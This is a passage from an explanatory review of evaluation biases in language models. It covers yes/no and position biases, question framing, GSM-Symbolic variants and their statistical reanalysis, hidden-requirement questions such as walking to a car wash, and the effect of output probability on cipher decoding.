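Language models therefore no longer have a general preference for "no". Some recent models lean towards "yes", and others hardly lean either way. Reasoning greatly reduced the bias towards "no" in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5, though some responses from both models could not be scored.

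These pulls have the most effect when a model does not clearly favour one course of action. Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course was on numerical scales. When a model rated one course clearly higher, the wording of the yes-or-no question made little difference, but when the ratings were nearly equal, the wording could decide the answer. But indecision alone does not produce a bias. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet GPT-5.4 mini had a word pull of only +0.01.

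When the models stated a decision in their own words, 97.5% of responses clearly chose a course. The median correlation between these choices and the numerical ratings was 0.87. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences that the yes-or-no format partly hid.

Huang's most striking claim, that GPT-5.6 Luna has an attachment to the affirmative verdict, is less secure. In one version of the test, the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", and the study varied which letter meant which. With reasoning off, the model showed a pull of +0.42 towards whichever letter meant "yes", although it had almost no preference between the words themselves. The study's supplement reports a retest that fully rewrote the questions, as Cheung and colleagues did, instead of swapping "approve" and "oppose". The pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and zero was within the margin of error. Much of the effect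 may therefore depend on how the model handles "oppose".

### Rotating the options

Researchers use the same method when a model judges which of two texts is better. Suppose a model compares essays X and Y 100 times in each order, and picks X 80 times when X comes first and 40 times when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a 60% preference for X. Half the difference, 20 percentage points, is the effect of coming first. A researcher who used only one order would report a clear win for X or a win for Y, depending on which one.

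Removing the effect of position from a four-option question requires showing each answer once in every position. If a model is correct 90% of the time when the right answer comes first, 70% when it comes second or third, and 50% when it comes last, its accuracy without the position effect is the average, 70%. It would score much higher on a test where the right answer usually came first.

If the first option is always labelled A, rotating the options still leaves letter bias confounded with position bias. Huang varied letters and positions separately in the questions where A and B stood for "yes" and "no". Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had a pull of 0.32 towards the letter B and 0.09 towards the first position. Sonnet 5 had a pull of 0.07 towards B and 0.22 towards the last position. If A had always come first, both models would have shown a similar overall pull towards the second option,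 0.24 for Opus 5 and 0.29 for Sonnet 5. Reordering the options while each kept its letter would correct Sonnet 5's main bias but leave most of Opus 5's in place.

The direction of the position effect also varies between companies. On the yes-or-no questions, both Google models in the study leaned slightly towards the first option, while every sizable position effect in a Claude model was towards the last. A correction that works for one model could increase the bias in another, so averaging over both orders is safer than subtracting a fixed amount.

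A judging model does not always have a position bias. To score the free-text decisions, Huang used other models to identify which course each response had chosen. Reversing the order of the two courses in the judge's prompt never switched a verdict from one course to the other. But this task is easy because the response usually names its choice, and order could matter much more when a judge compares two essays of similar quality.

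### Questions that name an answer

A question can also suggest its own answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested this with 294 cases in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The right category is "courts". The facts stay the same, but one version of the question is "Is this a courts question?" and another is "Is this a consumer question?"

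Nine open-weight models answered the legal, financial and medical questions. When they had to pick from four options after a neutral question, they were right 55% to 62% of the time. These are the results for five of them when the question itself named an option:

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
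| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

The smaller models followed the suggestion whether it was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the 70B model when the question suggested the right answer, probably because it accepted any suggested answer. The larger model's accuracy changed by only 6 points, compared with 50 for the smaller one. A suggestion from the person asking can carry some information, but it should not halve the accuracy of a model that can read the full case.

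Kim and colleagues also tested misleading premises, for example by pointing to the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop. They conclude that a premise has a real effect by itself but adds almost nothing once the question also names an option. However, with only a misleading premise, the models scored 67% to 85%, well above their results on the neutral question. In the published templates for this condition, the question still names the right answer, as in "Is this a courts question based on...?", which may explain the higher scores. The comparison therefore can't show how much a misleading premise matters by itself.

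No model in the paper answered every yes-or-no question correctly for even one case. Each case had about 63 such questions, so a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly would get them all right in only 4% of cases (0.95⁶³ ≈ 0.04). Some questions are also ambiguous. One template asks "Is this not a courts question?", and the answer key requires "no" when it is one, but many English speakers would answer "yes" to mean that it is. A single question like this can make a competent model fail the whole case.

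On the individual yes-or-no questions, the models scored between 52% and 61%. Always answering "yes" would score 50%, because every question has a negated version with the opposite answer. These scores are poor even allowing for ambiguity, but the models had to answer at once, in at most eight tokens, so the scores are weak evidence about models that reason first.

The robot test used GPT-4.1 mini and varied the reason given for an instruction. The robot was told to put a candle and other objects on a table, with either a suitable reason ("for decoration") or an unsuitable one ("for clearing the table"). The effect was small. On average, the robot completed 55% of the task with suitable reasons, 52% with unsuitable ones and 56% with none.

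### Three possible origins

In their survey, Song and colleagues class such effects as cognitive biases and attribute them to human text, model architecture and training on human ratings.

Models probably pick up some biases from human text, because it records people's biased judgements and models learn to predict it. The main evidence comes from Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took pretrained models whose usual instruction data had led to different patterns of bias, and swapped the data between them. Across more than 30 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Repeating the training with different random seeds also changed the biases somewhat, so a difference between two individual models can be partly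 due to chance.

Cheung and colleagues' final experiment seems to show the opposite. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot made from it, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur's result shows that further training does not by itself produce them.

The two findings are compatible because the swap compared patterns of bias, while the Llama experiment compared the strength of bias. Suppose pretrained model P scores 0.1 for anchoring and 0.3 for framing, model Q scores 0.3 and 0.1, and tuning on any instruction dataset adds 0.2 to each score. Two versions of P tuned on different datasets would both score 0.3 and 0.5, while any tuned version of Q would score 0.5 and 0.3. The pattern would depend only on the pretrained model, even though tuning had supplied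 half of the total bias. The Llama result also requires checking whether the pretrained model's answers depended on the dilemma. If they hardly did, the model would show no bias, but it would show no moral judgement either.

The second source is causal masking, a design feature of most language models. As the model processes a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones. It therefore processes option A without access to option B, but can use A when it processes B. Song and colleagues cite work showing that this can create order effects regardless of the training data. Causal masking can't explain why a model still favors "no" when researchers have balanced the order. If the Claude and Google models share this design, it also doesn't determine which position a model favors, because their position effects ran in opposite directions.

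The third source is training on human ratings, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of replies that people score highly. Song and colleagues argue that this amplifies biases because the raters are biased themselves. That could explain omission bias, which people share, but it is a poor explanation of the yes–no bias, which was small in people. Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the biases came from training models towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. Raters who reward caution might teach a model to answer "no" without having that habit themselves. The differences between recent models fit this account, because each company trains its models differently.

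But the Llama chatbot went through more than one kind of training, so comparing its first and last versions can't show which kind was responsible. The swap experiment doesn't settle this either, because it exchanged instruction data, not ratings. A direct test would measure the same model after each stage of training, then repeat the rating stage with raters who reward caution less.

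## School arithmetic with changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

Changing the names or numbers in a school word problem doesn't change how to solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this in *GSM-Symbolic* to test whether language models could really solve the problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, or relied on similar problems in their training data.

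Researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used a program to fill in each template in 50 ways, producing 5,000 new problems. In one template, a woman gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for a young relative. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the toys to a given total, and the question is how many balls the tube held.

| | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
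|---|---|---|---|
| People | Sophie, nephew | Valeria, nephew | Elena, cousin |
| Blocks | 31 | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 47 | 40 |
| Rings | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 62 | 238 | 200 |
| Answer | 14 | 90 | 123 |

Variant 1 comes from the benchmark, and variant 2 is an invented example that fits the template. In both, the solver adds the first three numbers and subtracts the sum from the total.

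Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples before every problem. The table shows results for six of the models. Its last column comes from a separate test in which each problem also contained an irrelevant clause.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
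| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Three of the 25 models, including o1-mini, scored higher on the variants than on the originals, although the paper's summary states that all the models did worse when the numbers changed. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also proposed a much broader explanation, that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

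GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of some problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so the same call costs $18. On problems with two such additions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while o1-preview's was 94.0%. But these additions change the solution, so a lower score doesn't show that a model is sensitive to task context.

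### How much variation to expect

The 5,000 variants form 50 sets of 100 problems, one from each template. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on these sets were about 15 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that such variation is normal. If a model solves each problem independently with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number it solves out of *N* is

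√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

For *p* = 0.821 and *N* = 100, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The standard deviation of Phi-3.5-mini's scores was slightly lower, at 3.4 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a pupil should solve every version of a school problem or none, depending on whether they understand it. On this view, even a little variation in results counts against genuine reasoning. They accept that the drop in scores is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They also concede that people make slips, but think, without having tested it, that these are very rare on simple problems. Variation shows that a model sometimes fails at problems it can solve, but not whether the cause is a slip in arithmetic or a poor grasp of the problem.

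Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the toy template can't produce the original problem, because it requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, while the original has 62 and 14. Using separate addition tests, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was 0.8 points. Both estimates rest on a single template.

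### Why 50 variants are not 50 independent observations

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the comparison between original problems and their variants on 20 of the 25 models. Their analysis accounted for the fact that a model that solves one variant of a problem is more likely to solve the others.

Suppose a model doesn't realize that the toy problem calls for subtraction. It will probably fail all 50 variants, but these failures reveal only one weakness. Measuring one person's height 50 times says little about the average height of a population, and the same is true here. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers that *k* templates with *m* variants each are worth is

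*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same problem. With 100 templates, 50 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers are worth only about 196 independent ones. The psychologist Herbert Clark described a similar mistake in 1973, when researchers tested people on a few words and generalized to the whole language. The comparison has a further limit, because there are only 100 original problems and each model answered each of them once.

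A mixed model handles this by giving every template its own level of difficulty. (A "model" here is a statistical formula, not a language model.) In this case, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term *u* differs between templates but is the same for an original and all its variants. The term *b* measures the change from original to variant after allowing for these differences. It is easier to read as an odds ratio, *e* to the power *b*. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the odds ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on an original problem, its odds on a variant are 0.92 to 1 (48%).

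To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times for each language model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They kept each original problem together with all 50 of its variants, so the variants did not count as separate problems.

The change in accuracy was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. After correction for the number of models tested, only phi-2's result remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants.

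A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 7.1 points lower on the variants, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.078). Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered the same 100 originals, and unusually easy originals would produce a drop in every model. The re-evaluation undermines claims about most individual models, but a modest overall decline still needs explaining.

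The rerun also suggests a mistake in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested several models before and after instruction tuning. For five of these pairs, they report the same score and standard deviation on the variants for both models. They report that the pretrained Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, where its tuned version also scored 25.6%. In the rerun, the pretrained model scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Długosz and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to model versions and prompt details. But the largest ones all involve pretrained models from these five pairs, so someone may have copied the tuned models' scores into the wrong rows.

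### Larger numbers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, as expected from the toy template. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of numbers at or below a threshold in each set and takes the largest difference across all thresholds. It was 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues judged that the size of the numbers could not explain much of the drop in accuracy. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But this small difference grows over several calculations. If a problem needs four, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the variants' rate. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for a drop of about two points in this model. The original study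 reported a drop of 7.9 points, and the rerun found 3.4.

To include number size in the mixed model, Długosz and colleagues defined the digit load of a problem as

γ = sum of log₁₀ *n* over the whole numbers *n* written as digits in the text

A problem with the numbers 3 and 12 has a load of 0.48 + 1.08 = 1.56, and one with 40 and 125 has a load of 1.60 + 2.10 = 3.70. In the toy example, the load rises from 5.14 in Sophie's problem to 7.38 in Valeria's. For phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so going from 1.56 to 3.70 would reduce an 80% chance of success to about 69%.

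The measure is crude. It leaves out fractions and numbers written as words, and gives 40 + 125 the same load as 40 × 125, although the multiplication is harder. Larger numbers are also rarer in training text, which could itself cause errors.

With the original prompt, a higher load went with lower accuracy in four of the eight models that had shown a significant drop. When the formula included the load, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight. The loss of significance in the other four does not show that number size explained their drops. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, more than halfway to no effect on the formula's logarithmic scale. The first-generation Gemma 2B's odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, so its drop was nearly as large as before, though no longer significant.

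### Rewriting the solved examples

The same eight models then answered the problems with four new prompts. These kept the eight solved example problems but rewrote their solutions, and each prompt tested a possible cause of the drop:

- **Reworded:** the solutions use different phrases. If a model depends on the familiar wording of GSM8K solutions, its results should change.
- **With headings:** each solution first lists the given quantities and what to find. This should help a model that struggles with variable binding, which means keeping track of which number belongs to which thing.
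- **Code:** the model writes a short Python program, and a computer runs it. The model has to set up the calculation but doesn't have to carry it out.
- **Code with headings:** the program also lists the given quantities and what to find.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original problems to the variants. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

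| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | With headings | Code | Code with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3* | −8.0* | −17.0* | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0* | −10.1* | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | −7.9* | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | −7.6* | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

phi-2 provides the clearest diagnosis. With plain code, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals rose only from 60% to 63%. A model that didn't understand the problems could not have written so many correct programs, so its main difficulty was probably arithmetic. Part of the original drop may also come from formatting, because phi-2 often gave no answer at all to the original prompt.

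Długosz and colleagues attribute Gemma 2B's errors to weak variable binding because its accuracy no longer dropped on the variants when the prompt had headings. The scores don't support this well. Compared with the reworded prompt, the headings raised accuracy on the variants from 10.9% to 14.5% but lowered it on the originals from 21% to 12%. The gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the originals, which a helpful aid should not cause.

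The scores of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, dropped significantly only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not seem to be the cause. By eliminating other explanations, Długosz and colleagues conclude that these two models rely on patterns learnt in training. But the scores still dropped by 5.5 and 4.3 points with the reworded prompt, which is too much to rule out a real effect.

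The prompt format alone lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy. On the original problems, it fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prompt and to 16% with headings, and many of the model's answers were empty. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people doing badly when they attempt two tasks at once. A simpler explanation is that this model had no instruction tuning and only continues text. After an unfamiliar layout, it may end the text or begin a new question instead of answering the last one.

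The prompts also differ in more ways than the researchers intended. In one example, a man loses 23 of his 58 golf balls and then 2 more. The original solution subtracts 23 and then 2, but the reworded one adds 23 and 2, then subtracts 25. A model's results could therefore change because of the method rather than the wording. Długosz and colleagues describe their explanations as hypotheses that need to be checked by looking inside the models.

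### Irrelevant clauses

The re-evaluation did not cover irrelevant clauses, which had the largest effects in the original study. It also included no OpenAI models and no models with more than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The current prices add up to $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

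The kiwi error may come from a reasonable guess about what the question means. People rarely mention that some fruit is small without a reason, and perhaps Oliver doesn't want to count the small ones. This explanation is less plausible for Liam's problem, because the question asks about current prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant clause of this kind. That should have made the intended reading clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. They don't report this check for o1-preview or GPT-4o.

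*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested the ambiguity explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

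Some of the rejected clauses were clearly relevant. In one, officials had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which changes the score. But another gave last month's sale price, which should not matter to someone who pays today, much like last year's prices in Liam's problem. A filter that relies on a language model may remove exactly the clauses that mislead language models. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two models agreed only weakly about which to keep, though the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would provide a more independent check. The result casts doubt on whether the original drop shows an inability to reason, but it does not show that current models ignore every detail a person would ignore.

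Tests in Bangla still found large effects. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when school problems contained two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, although they wrote about five times as much text as ordinary models. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without reasoning training, had the worst result, falling from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful details were quantities that belonged to another person or thing in the problem. Models have seen less Bangla than English in training, so these effects may be larger than in English.

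*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, put much more attention on irrelevant text when it got a problem wrong. Attention is the part of a network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The extra attention could have caused the errors, but it could also have followed from a mistake earlier in the reasoning, because using an irrelevant number requires attending to it.

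### Walking to the car wash

An irrelevant clause can lead a model to use a detail that it should ignore. In some everyday questions, an obvious detail can instead lead a model to miss an unstated requirement. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the question states the distance but not the need to bring the car. In one of its examples, a model recommended walking unless the person had trouble getting around.

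The text around a question can change a model's answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 trials when the prompt contained only a set of reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, like those companies use in products, the model recommended driving in 0 out of 20 trials with the first and 6 out of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving. A program scored the answers by looking for set phrases, so some scores may be wrong.

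Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. They suggest also asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that took into account whether the car was needed should now say "walk", while one that tends to recommend driving will still say "drive".

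One study measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would have preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

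The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving, but mainly because it hardly favoured walking to begin with. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, and a score below zero means a preference for driving. The car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, which was enough to change the answer. The models had to answer immediately in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how they answer after reasoning.

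Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in one fact. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes a hidden requirement and changes which action people prefer. Ten models answered both questions in each pair with their usual reasoning settings. The table shows how often five of the models and the human raters chose the action that meets the requirement.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
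|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it often acted on a requirement that no longer applied. A test with only the questions from the first column would not have revealed this error. All ten models made this error more often than they overlooked a real requirement. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

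The two mistakes also have different consequences. Driving to buy a gift card is unnecessary but works, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, so an unsure adviser might sensibly recommend driving. But a model can give the right answer out of caution without identifying the requirement, which can make a remedy look better than it is. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions with hidden requirements, but did not improve its ability to distinguish the paired versions.

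Tests of irrelevant clauses could use the same design. A model that ignores every aside would correctly answer 190 to the kiwi problem, but it would also answer 190 if Oliver had eaten five of Sunday's kiwis, when the right answer is 185. Only a model that gets both versions right has distinguished relevant details from irrelevant ones.

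## Ciphers and other tasks where rare answers are harder

In 2023, GPT-4 decoded about half of a set of messages in which each letter was shifted 13 places along the alphabet. When the same messages were shifted only two places, it decoded 2% of them. A person counting along the alphabet would, if anything, find the two-place shift easier, but that shift is much rarer on the internet.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, set out to predict such errors from what models learn to do in pretraining. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) Biologists reason in a similar way when they expect birds that hide thousands of seeds to have a good memory for places. For tasks with a single correct answer, the researchers made three predictions:

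- **Task probability:** models do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally complex rare ones.
- **Output probability:** models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the question contains likely text, but this effect is weaker.

McCoy and colleagues claim that rare cases are harder for a model, but not impossible. They therefore chose tasks on which models made many mistakes, and in most tests they asked for an answer without intermediate steps.

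### Decoding a shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding "bjy" with a shift of 13 means moving each letter back 13 places, so b becomes o, j becomes w and y becomes l, which gives "owl". With a shift of 2, the code for "owl" would be "qyn".

The three most common cipher shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet users hide spoilers and puzzle answers with 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary news sentences encoded with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts.

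The order of the top three doesn't fit the prediction, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, had a different mix of shifts. Small shifts also require less counting, which may have helped.

To vary output probability, the researchers replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. Other tasks gave similar results:

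| What varies | Common or likely version | GPT-4 | Rare or unlikely version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse order | 32% |
| Task | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Output | Reverse a list of words to give a normal sentence | 97% | Reverse a list to give a scrambled one | 53% |
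| Input | Encode a normal sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | Encode a scrambled one | 11% |

GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and web text mentions those two orders about equally often. This suggests that reverse order is not inherently harder than forward order.

### How a likely wrong answer can win

A more precise test replaced one word of a normal sentence with an unlikely word that has a similar spelling. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". On such sentences, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the original sentence more often than the correct answer. The hypothesis, like a subtraction bug, predicts the specific wrong answer as well as the low score.

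McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which is how well a possible answer accounts for the coded text. The second is the prior, which is how probable the answer is before considering the coded text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior makes no difference. A model that has only partly learned the cipher gives some likelihood to near misses.

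Here is an example with invented numbers, in which "owl" and "own" are the only candidates for "bjy":

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood, weak decoder | Product | Likelihood, better decoder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| own | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.00200 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |

For the weak decoder, "owl" explains the code 90 times better than "own" does, but "own" is 400 times more likely to end the sentence. It therefore gives "own" a probability of 82% (400 ÷ (400 + 90)). The better decoder has the same prior but gives "owl" a probability of 69%.

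If a model has barely learned the cipher, the likelihoods are nearly the same for every answer, so the prior largely determines the output. For example, with a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The prior can explain some errors only if it reflects the prompt as well as how common a word is. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, presumably because the instructions were about ciphers. But if the prior can depend on anything in the prompt, the account can explain more errors after the fact and predicts fewer of them in advance.

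The researchers do not claim that a model calculates a likelihood and a prior. The results also don't isolate next-word prediction as the cause. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that any system that models the statistics of text would probably be sensitive to the text's probability. In that larger test of five models, four did unusually well with a shift of 13, while Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on all the ciphers. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

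### Why the answer matters more than the question

Output probability can affect a model whenever it is unsure of the answer. Input probability should matter only when the task requires the model to have learned something about that particular input. Recalling a person's birthday is one such task, because the name doesn't reveal the date. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

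With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or backward leads to the same letter. The difference is that the model reads gibberish and writes English when decoding, and reads English and writes gibberish when encoding. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of normal sentences correctly but encoded only 21%, so an unlikely answer seems to lower accuracy more than an unlikely question does. This assumes that the model had about as much practice encoding as decoding.

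### Three influences on step-by-step decoding

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied the effect of having a model write out each letter before answering. They used seven-letter words, from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with all 25 shifts. Writing out the letters raised GPT-4's average accuracy from near zero to 32%. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the underlying arithmetic.

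A statistical analysis found separate effects of output probability, how common the shift was, and how many places each letter had to move. The researchers attribute the second to memorization and the third to noise, meaning a chance of error in each small step. The written letters help to show where the first two come in. The table gives the number of words out of 100:

| Shift and type of word | All letters right | Final answer right | Wrong letters, right answer | Right letters, wrong answer |
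|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, common | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| 4, common | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly equally often for common and nonsense words. The large difference in accuracy, 70% against 26%, arose when it combined the letters into an answer. A model that has written S, T, A and Z may answer "STAY", which is a mistake if the answer is "STAZ" but a correction if the Z was wrong. (The paper says that final answers were generally less accurate than the letters, but they were more accurate in three of these four rows.)

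GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters on 19 nonsense words with a shift of 13, but on only one with a shift of 4. Output probability can't explain this difference. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorized the more common shift-13 cipher, which gave it a second way to get from the coded text to the answer.

Reading only the reasoning traces would mislead an analyst, since 55 of the 70 correct answers in the first row followed a wrong trace. But writing out the letters did improve accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about its level without any steps.

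The noise had some structure too. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, apart from the peak at 13. This makes sense if the model takes the shorter way round the alphabet, which for a shift of *n* takes

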